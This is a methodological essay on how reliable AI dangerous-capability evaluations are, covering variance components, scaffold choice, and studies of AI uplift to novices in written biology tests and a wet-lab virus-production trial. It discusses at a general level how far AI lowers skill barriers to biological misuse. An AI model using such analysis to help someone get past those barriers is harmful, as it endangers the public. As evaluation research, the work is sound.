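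This extends a formula that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied to tasks and scaffolds. The extended formula omits the components for task, prompt and scaffold alone because a hard task or a poor scaffold that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking.

A capability threshold, however, concerns how well one model performs, not how it ranks. A poor scaffold that hurts every model equally could keep them all below the threshold. The error variance of a single model's score therefore includes the missing components:

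V<sub>score</sub> = V<sub>error</sub> + V<sub>task</sub>/*T* + V<sub>prompt</sub>/*P* + V<sub>scaffold</sub>/*S*

With 40 tasks, one prompt, one scaffold and four runs, V<sub>score</sub> is about 202, and its square root, the standard error, is 14.2 points. The choice of scaffold contributes √(60 + 80), or 11.8 points. The choice of tasks contributes √(1,300/40), or 5.7 points, and the choice of prompt contributes √(10 + 10), or 4.5 points. The remaining sources contribute 3.1 points. These contributions add up to more than 14.2 because they combine as squares. In this invented case, the designer should deal with the scaffold first.

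The follow-up calculation, called a decision study, uses the same formulas with other values of *T*, *P*, *S* and *R*. Each design below uses 160 attempts per model.

| Tasks | Prompts | Scaffolds | Runs | Reliability of ranking | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.65 | 14.2 points |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 13.2 points |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.82 | 10.7 points |
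| 40 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.82 | 9.6 points |

Using four scaffolds improves reliability far more than quadrupling the number of tasks, which barely helps. With one scaffold and one prompt, even unlimited tasks would raise reliability only to 0.69, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the interactions of the model with the scaffold and the prompt. With four scaffolds, 26 tasks are enough for a reliability of 0.80, which takes 104 attempts per model.

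Real evaluations have the same kind of ceiling. On general agent benchmarks covering skills such as coding and web browsing, Hardy and colleagues estimated that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Anand derived the same limit for evaluations with a single AI judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used simulations to show that reported intervals which ignore the choice of prompt and judge miss the true value more often as the number of tasks grows, because they narrow around a score that those choices have shifted.

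Messing recommends estimating the variance components in a small pilot that crosses the factors likely to vary in practice. In Messing's applications, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. The pilot needs at least two runs of each combination to distinguish random variation between runs from the interaction among all the factors.

The estimates can be very imprecise when a study has few scaffolds or models. Each benchmark in Hardy and colleagues' main dataset has only two or three scaffolds. With three scaffolds and no other noise, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between scaffolds runs from about half to six times the estimate. With five models, Gringras's reliability estimate for a set of safety benchmarks had an interval from 0 to 0.88. Reliability also falls when the models in a study are similar, even if the evaluation is unchanged. Anand therefore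 prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluation can detect, which doesn't depend on the variance between models.

The coefficient also depends on the claim. If everyone will use one particular scaffold, the interaction between model and scaffold is a real difference between products and counts as signal. Treating it as signal raises reliability from 0.65 to 0.91 in the first design in the table, without any new runs. It also narrows the claim, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains for essay prompts. Hardy and colleagues found a similar gap in real data, with reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for combinations of model and scaffold but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves.

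Generalizability theory treats scaffolds as random draws from a population and averages over them. This doesn't quite fit a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a capable attacker would look for the best scaffold. A generalizability study can show that the choice of scaffold matters a lot, but its average will understate what the model can do with the best one.

### Why "best minus worst" exaggerates

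Trying several scaffolds and reporting the gap between the best and worst scores overstates the effect of scaffold choice on average, because the gap can't be negative and noise tends to widen it. Suppose three scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points. The expected gap from luck alone is 1.69 × 5, or about 8.5 points. The multiplier grows with the number of scaffolds, from 1.13 for two to 2.06 for four and 3.08 for ten, so ten equally good scaffolds would show an expected gap of about 15 points.

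Matching the tasks across scaffolds reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It cancels the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks but leaves the noise that the scores don't share, so the relevant standard error is the one for that remaining noise.

A bootstrap interval for the gap doesn't solve the problem either. The gap is zero or more in every resample, so an interval that excludes zero is no evidence of a real difference. Starace found a gap of 6 points for GPT-5.5 on the harder GAIA questions and called it borderline because the interval narrowly excluded zero. With a standard error of 5 points per score, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap larger than 6 points most of the time. A gap would have to exceed about 17 points to be significant at the 5% level, as the 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 does.

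Picking the largest gap among several models adds a second layer of selection. Starace predicted in advance that at least one of five models would show a gap of 10 points or more. With the same standard error, three equally effective scaffolds would show a gap that large by chance 33% of the time for one model, and 87% of the time for at least one of five. Starace also used a regression, which avoids this selection, to test whether scaffold effects differ between models, and found that they do. Zhang and colleagues support their argument with many published gaps between scaffolds, but they don't correct these for noise, and some are the largest in a group. The gaps are therefore a poor guide to the typical effect, although some are too large to be mostly luck.

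A better estimate subtracts the variance due to noise from the variance of the scores. Suppose three scaffolds score 40%, 45% and 52%, each with a standard error of 5 points. The variance of the scores is 36.3, and subtracting the 25 due to noise leaves 11.3, which is a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Three scaffolds drawn from a population with that standard deviation would have a true gap between best and worst of about 6 points on average, half the observed gap of 12. A designer who does need the best scaffold can guard against overstating its advantage by choosing it on half of the tasks and measuring the advantage on the other half.

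### Comparing effects on a common scale

Percentage points are the easiest scale to understand, and they suit a threshold stated as a success rate. They are misleading near 0% and 100%, because the same improvement in ability changes the score less when a test is very hard or very easy. For example, a scaffold that adds 15 points to a score of 40% can't add 15 points to a score of 90%.

Log-odds largely avoid this. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and an effect is the difference between two such values. A rise from 40% to 55% is an effect of 0.61. The same effect would move a score from 90% to 94%, or from 2% to 3.6%. Multiplying a small effect by 100 × *p*(1 − *p*) converts it back to percentage points. This factor is 25 at a success rate of 50% but only 9 at 90%.

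The scale assumes that a factor shifts the log-odds equally at every level of difficulty. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger assumption. It predicts the log-odds of success on a coding task as the model's ability plus the scaffold's ability minus the task's difficulty. This formula cannot represent a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another, as happened in Gringras's sycophancy test.

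An effect in log-odds can also be badly wrong if it is calculated from average scores. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds of every task raises the average only to 55%, so the effect calculated from the averages is 0.21 instead of 1. Evaluators should therefore estimate the effect from results on individual tasks. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so evaluators can't use Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench to measure how much any change to the test would matter.

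A third scale is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work which found that difficulty in log-odds rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by *b*, a factor that raises the log-odds by *d* lengthens the time horizon by *d*/*b* doublings. If *b* is 0.6, an effect of 0.61 roughly doubles the time horizon.

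Expressing the effect as doublings of the time horizon is more vivid than using log-odds, but it requires human completion times for the tasks and the same slope under both settings. The slope may well differ between settings. For example, a larger token budget should help most on long tasks, in which case no single number of doublings describes its effect. The conversion is also risky when the new horizon is longer than any task in the test.

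Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time converts the effect into months. If the best models' time horizon doubles every five months, one doubling equals five months of frontier progress. This scale is useful for questions such as how soon a model might cross a threshold, and it will later help to interpret the effects of token budgets. But if progress slows to one doubling every ten months, the effect of a scaffold that adds one doubling rises from five months to ten, even though the scaffold hasn't changed. The pace may also differ between coding, where researchers have most of their data, and biology.

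A general capability index can also be used to express a gap between models in months. Starace cites an audit of 4,766 papers in which the typical paper tested models 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. That gap is about nine months if the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and less than five months if it rises twice as fast.

Log-odds estimated task by task are probably the best common scale for ranking threats, with the result converted into points near the threshold that matters. Effects should stay unconverted when their scales have no sound conversion. Anand collected 157 published improvements and left 44 out of the analysis for this reason.

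### Threats that need an outside criterion

All these methods measure how scores change when the evaluator changes a setting, so they can't detect an error that is the same under every setting. If a written biology test leaves out hands-on skill, changing the prompt or scaffold won't reveal the omission. In a generalizability study, the model's ability to answer written questions counts as signal, so reliability can be close to 1 even if that ability has little to do with success in a laboratory.

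Hardy and Kim (2026) demonstrated the problem in education in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, where 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons using several prompts. They compared these ratings with expert ratings and with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, and their ratings were often negatively related to learning. The models shared much of the error, and the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of it. Combining the models' ratings worsened their match with learning. An evaluator who only varied models and prompts would have seen broad agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy.

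Hardy and Kim could see the error because they had an outside criterion, a measure closer to what they cared about. Messing also says that judging whether a test covers its construct requires outside data. To measure the effect of leaving part of a task out of a test, an evaluator needs results from both the test and a fuller version of the task, for the same models and comparable people. If AI help raised novices' scores by 20 points on a written test but their success rate in the laboratory by only 5 (invented figures), the 15-point difference would measure the effect of the missing part only if the two tasks were about equally hard, because the same benefit moves a very low success rate by only a few points.

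Such comparisons are rarer and less precise than comparisons between settings. A laboratory trial may take months and test only a few models. A designer who ranked threats only by the effects that are easy to measure would therefore tend to put prompts and scaffolds first and leave out the parts of the construct that the evaluation fails to test.

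## Construct underrepresentation: written biology tests and laboratory work

In biology, researchers have come closer than in any other field to measuring what a dangerous-capability evaluation leaves out. Two studies published in February 2026 used many of the same models to test how much AI helps novices, one on written and computer tasks and the other in a laboratory. AI helped a great deal on the written tasks, but its effect in the laboratory was too small to distinguish from zero. Construct underrepresentation is one possible reason for the difference, but there are several others.

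### What the written tests cover

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. Each question requires the person or model to pick out all the true statements from a list. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Similar tests cover work with human pathogens and general laboratory technique. LAB-Bench, which includes the ProtocolQA questions, also covers scientific literature, figures, databases and DNA sequences.

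All these tests state the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory first has to notice it. The tests also leave out manual skill, the choice of equipment, and the work of keeping an experiment going for days. Experts wrote many of the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know enough to ask such a question or to recognise a wrong answer.

Some computer tests come closer to practical work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can design DNA fragments and write code for a laboratory robot. Human experts averaged 33% on the design task and 20% on the robot task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the design task, but that score excludes the attempts it refused, which were more than half.

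Liu and colleagues also ran code from an older model, o4-mini-high, on a real robot. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, a higher success rate than in simulation. They suspect the model did worse in simulation because it often failed to check its work there, whereas in the laboratory a human assistant passed error messages back to it until the code ran. A computer test can therefore understate practical success as well as overstate it. But the robot did the manual work, and the benchmark covers only some of the steps towards a dangerous result.

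### Novices on written and computer tasks

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices tasks from eight tests. (A different Zhang and colleagues wrote about scaffolds.) Ten of the novices, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the question sets over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. They typically did one longer task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. People with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Everyone could use the internet.

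AI access raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the human-pathogen test. Novices with AI outscored experts without AI, who scored 22.2% and 31.0% on these two tests. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

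The exception was a long virology design task, on which people scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suggest that this removed the advantage AI users would have had in finding it. If so, some of the benefit on the other tasks may have come from AI helping people find information. The evidence is weak because it comes from one task with about 15 participants and faulty instructions.

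The main result also has weaknesses. Only ten people answered all the question sets, so the study shows little about how much novices differ. Participants could find some of the questions online, and the researchers trusted them not to look at the answers.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial whose results the forecasters had overestimated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic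 sequence, with safe substitutes for anything dangerous.

Participants received no protocol or technical instruction. They all had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were assigned to groups. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals probably mattered less than they would for the public. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

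The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling designed DNA) and virus production. Only nine people completed all three. The table gives each task's results, with odds ratios and approximate 95% intervals calculated from the trial's success rates.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
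| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.3 (0.6–2.9) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.8 (0.9–3.5) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.8 (0.4–1.9) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.7 (0.7–4.1) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.6 (0.5–5.3) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 (0.2–3.0) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference. But attendance could depend on how well the work was going, so this comparison is less trustworthy than one that includes everyone.

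Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the results they had planned to report.

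They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, although Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts overstate the evidence because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. A statistical model that treats progress through each task as a single outcome gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. Most likely, AI gave a modest benefit and helped people start the tasks more than it helped them finish.

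### The two results on one scale

The written study's estimate of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while the laboratory estimate of 1.42 is a risk ratio, so the two can't be compared directly. The written study's summary describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but Zhang and colleagues label the interval around 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds-ratio interval, and their accuracy figures are consistent with that label. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, whereas multiplying the accuracy itself would give 21%.

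The written result corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3 if the 5% starting point is treated as exact. For someone with a 5% chance of success, AI would raise the chance to 18% according to the written study and to 7% (interval about 4% to 13%) according to the laboratory estimate.

Dividing 3.6 by 1.42 gives 2.5, with a rough interval from 1.2 to 5.3. This figure is similar to the ratio of odds ratios that medical researchers use to measure the effects of flaws in trials. If the two studies had differed only in whether the work was written or practical, the figure would mean that written tasks overstate AI's benefit in the laboratory by a factor of about 2.5.

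The studies also differed in their participants, duration and AI tools. Most of the laboratory participants were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields, while most of the written answers came from people with no scientific training. The laboratory work lasted up to 156 hours, and the longest written task took at most 13. Only some of the models were available in both studies. People in the written study could also use a Google tool that produces research reports, and people in the laboratory gained access to GPT-5 towards the end. Any of these differences could have contributed to the factor of 2.5, so it does not isolate the effect of construct underrepresentation, and the interval around it covers only random error.

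A high baseline success rate also limits how large a risk ratio can be. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, so AI could not have doubled that rate. Odds ratios have no such limit, and they are still higher for the written tasks (4.16) than for the five laboratory tasks (0.8 to 1.8).

### Low statistical power

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial could detect only very large effects. With five successes in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the rate, for a significant result. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised core completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would have raised it to about 17%. The trial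 could therefore reliably detect roughly a tripling of success. It would probably have missed a doubling, which could matter a good deal if many people tried to make a weapon.

Low power explains why a modest benefit would not reach significance, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised core completion to about 23%, and the trial had more than an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. The interval for the core tasks, from 0.2 to 3.0, also excludes an odds ratio of 4.16.

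### Wrong advice from the models

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on the common view that the trial is evidence that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on molecular cloning, which begins with a planning problem that participants can solve entirely on a computer.

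Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what people used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong DNA and four more had chosen an unsuitable method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage, which had appeared to be 21% (12 of 56), was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29).

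About half of the people who requested materials thus had a plan that would have failed however skilled they were. Computer tests cover problems like choosing the right DNA, yet models that did well on biology benchmarks still gave novices wrong answers to this one. One reason may be the way novices asked, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A benchmark with expert-written questions doesn't test how models respond to novices' own prompts, and that omission may matter as much as the lack of laboratory work.

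The figures allow a rough estimate of how much good advice could have helped. If all 60 people who started had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, that would have been about 25 of the 77, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. The odds ratio would be about 2.1, half of the 4.16 on written tasks. The 41% is probably generous, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory, but good advice might also have got some of the other 17 people started. Wrong advice could therefore account for much of the missing benefit on this task, but probably not all of it.

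It is harder to show that the advice made people worse off. The internet-only group did slightly better at cloning, but Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates under the looser definition of "correct". To blame the models for the failed plans, we would need to know how often people without AI also used the wrong DNA or method. The models may simply have failed to prevent mistakes that novices would have made anyway.

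Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in earlier advice, and that these models recommend the right DNA and method where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong ones. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is still written answers to prompts. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that tests novices with 2026 models. Until someone does, the Active Site result is poor evidence that current models are safe, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

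### Poor use of the models

A model that can answer a question correctly can also fail to help because the person uses it badly. In the written study, models working alone often outscored novices who had access to them. The models scored 49.2% on the test of laboratory technique and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while novices with AI scored 25.3% and 42.2%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

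In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show things that a novice can't describe. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This evidence is weak because the interval for the odds ratio per standard-deviation increase in use runs from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a strong link. People who were struggling may also have used AI more, which would hide a benefit, and token counts are a poor measure of how well someone used AI.

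As with refusals, whether poor use of the models distorts the result depends on the claim. Ordinary novices write bad prompts, so a benchmark that leaves out bad prompts overstates the danger from novices using AI. But a trial with four hours of training understates what a determined attacker could do after months of practice with the models.

### Missing hands-on skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down or teach, including muscle memory, expert judgement and practices that a team develops together. If AI can't pass this knowledge on through text, written tests leave out the part of laboratory work where novices need the most help.

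The trial gives some support to this view. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does. Of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan, 17 still failed, although some may have run out of time. But the cell culture results are evidence against it. The researchers expected this task to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55.3% of novices managed it with only the internet.

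Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that treating tacit knowledge as one barrier groups skills that take days to learn with others that take years. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to carry out a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, which many students and amateurs already have.

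Those students mostly learned from teachers, so we can't infer from their numbers how quickly someone would learn alone. The trial is better evidence of that. Its 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work, and by the end many participants could do individual tasks but few could do all the core ones. This roughly fits Jia and colleagues' proposed timetable. It also means that lack of skill is a weaker barrier against someone willing to practise for a year.

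*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in the United States, with a more encouraging result for AI users. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the internet-only group as three of five, but its description of the attempts implies two.

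Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should record in detail where people get stuck rather than aim for statistical significance. The cloning reanalysis shows how useful those records can be, but measuring how much AI changes the success rate still requires a large sample.

Automation may reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some breakdowns, and nobody has tested whether it helps novices. But if such laboratories become widely available, a test of planning alone would omit fewer of the skills a user needs.

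### What the laboratory trial leaves out

The trial is a better proxy for the real task than a written test, but an imperfect one. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some tasks, all of which made the trial easier than the real task. But participants also could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks, which made it harder. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people who worked on the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

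The participants were also all novices, whereas some of the most worrying threat models involve trained scientists. AI might help trained scientists more because they can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers, or less because they need less help to begin with.

All the available trials with experts use written work. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on questions about creating biological threats. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later found larger effects with stronger models. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level experts did nearly twice as well on a virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, experts planning a catastrophic biological attack scored 0.64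 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a significant difference, although none of the plans was fully workable. These results are average scores, so they can't be converted into the risk ratios or odds ratios used for the novice trials.

No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. Evaluators therefore can't yet estimate whether written tests overstate or understate the threat from trained scientists who use AI, or by how much. GovAI calls for researchers to start piloting such laboratory trials now.

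## Scaffold choice

Changing only the scaffold can barely affect a model's score or shift it by 30 percentage points or more. Zhang and colleagues cite a gap of nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini on a set of coding problems. Most of the evidence comes from general coding or office tasks, though a few studies use hacking tasks, which are closer to dangerous capabilities.

### How a scaffold changes a score

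A scaffold turns the text a model writes into actions, such as running a command. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each component of a scaffold by adding components one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives a model little more than a command line. They used the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which a model must write a program that behaves like an existing one. With the minimal scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.1%.

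Tools for reading, editing and finding files raised the two scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. A to-do list for planning helped only slightly. The largest gains, 5.9 and 4.5 points, came from subagents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's. Subagents with general roles in software development lowered both scores.

Many scaffolds also shorten or summarise the history of a long task, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Here, doing so cut the text the models read by 54% and 77% but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because they lost details they needed later. All the components together still raised scores by 7.4 and 6.2 points. A more elaborate scaffold can therefore improve scores overall even if some of its components lower them.

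Scaffolds also differ in how they handle errors and when they stop. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that the Goose scaffold often failed by stopping when it was stuck, whereas OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns. A scaffold can also change a score by accident. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds used a different copy of the Node software from the grader's, which spoiled 13 attempts.

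### The GAIA comparison

Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis of the GAIA study before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The study compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan first. Planner-actor-rater divides planning, acting and checking among three roles, and the rater can send work back. Planner-then-executor writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation. Five models attempted 139 questions three times with each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 scheduled attempts finished.

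Claude Opus 4.7 had the study's largest gap, 28 points on the harder questions, where it scored 84% with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct. GPT-5.5's gaps were 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones, and none of the differences between its scaffolds was statistically significant. The table gives the gaps on the harder questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Best minus worst, crashes counted as failures | Best minus worst, crashes excluded | Difference between the two scaffolds with the same tools, crashes excluded |
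|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The crashes in the table came from a software fault that affected only Claude models running with the two planning scaffolds. It occurred when the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's context to save space. This happens in long runs, which probably involve harder questions. If so, excluding the crashed runs overstates the planning scaffolds' performance, and the true gap for Opus is between 14 and 28 points.

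ReAct's different tools are a bigger problem. It had a browser instead of a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. Opus's scores differed by only 1 point between the two scaffolds with the same tools, so its 28-point gap may come more from the tools than from how the scaffold organises the work.

Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length before answering, but turned this off to save money. A model that reasons before answering may need less planning from its scaffold, so the gaps might be smaller in evaluations that leave reasoning on, as OpenAI's tests of Astra did.

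### Smaller effects on coding tasks

Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Scores differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points. With one attempt per task, the interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18 points, so the study doesn't rule out an effect as large as the lower figure for Opus.

The scaffolds differed more strikingly in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But Goose's reported total works out at only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is implausibly low if Goose, like most scaffolds, sends the growing conversation back to the model at every turn. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands are more comparable, and OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenHands. *SWE-Bench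 Pro V2* found a similar ratio for one model, Kimi K3, which used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

Epoch AI, a research group, reported larger effects on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. These are maximums, so they overstate the typical effect.

METR tested whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were lowering models' measured performance. It compared ReAct with Anthropic's Claude Code on Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the data, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

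One possible reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering the user further help.

### Why the studies disagree

The quality of the weakest scaffold explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the weakest scaffold to the strongest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas switching models within a scaffold changed them by only 2.5 to 5. But they deliberately built the weakest scaffold without retries, context compression or checks on the model's work. METR's baselines were already good, so better scaffolds had less room to raise scores.

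Claims that scaffolds matter more than models depend just as much on the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar coding scores and found that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, while the scaffold explained 0.3%. Because each attempt either succeeds or fails, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 2.7 percentage points between the scaffolds' success rates. These rates are averaged over the models, so a scaffold could still help one model and hurt another.

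Task type probably accounts for some of the rest. Many GAIA questions require web research, so a different search tool can affect much of the test. Terminal-Bench Pro consists of command-line tasks, and all three of its scaffolds could run commands.

Models also respond differently to the same scaffold. On the harder GAIA questions, planner-actor-rater beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models (excluding crashes), but by only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5. METR's preliminary results show the opposite pattern, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct than in the more elaborate Triframe, and GPT-5 doing better in Triframe. Training may be one cause of these differences. In *DCAS* (2026), every model the researchers fine-tuned did worse in at least one scaffold it had not trained with.

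Some of the disagreement may be noise. GPT-5.5's 6-point difference on GAIA and the 8-point difference on Terminal-Bench Pro are both compatible with no effect.

### Do better models depend less on their scaffold?

In Starace's tests, stronger Claude models depended less on their scaffolds on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. On the easier questions, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, with crashes excluded. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, as many evaluators expect, and Epoch AI writes that scaffolds matter especially for weaker models.

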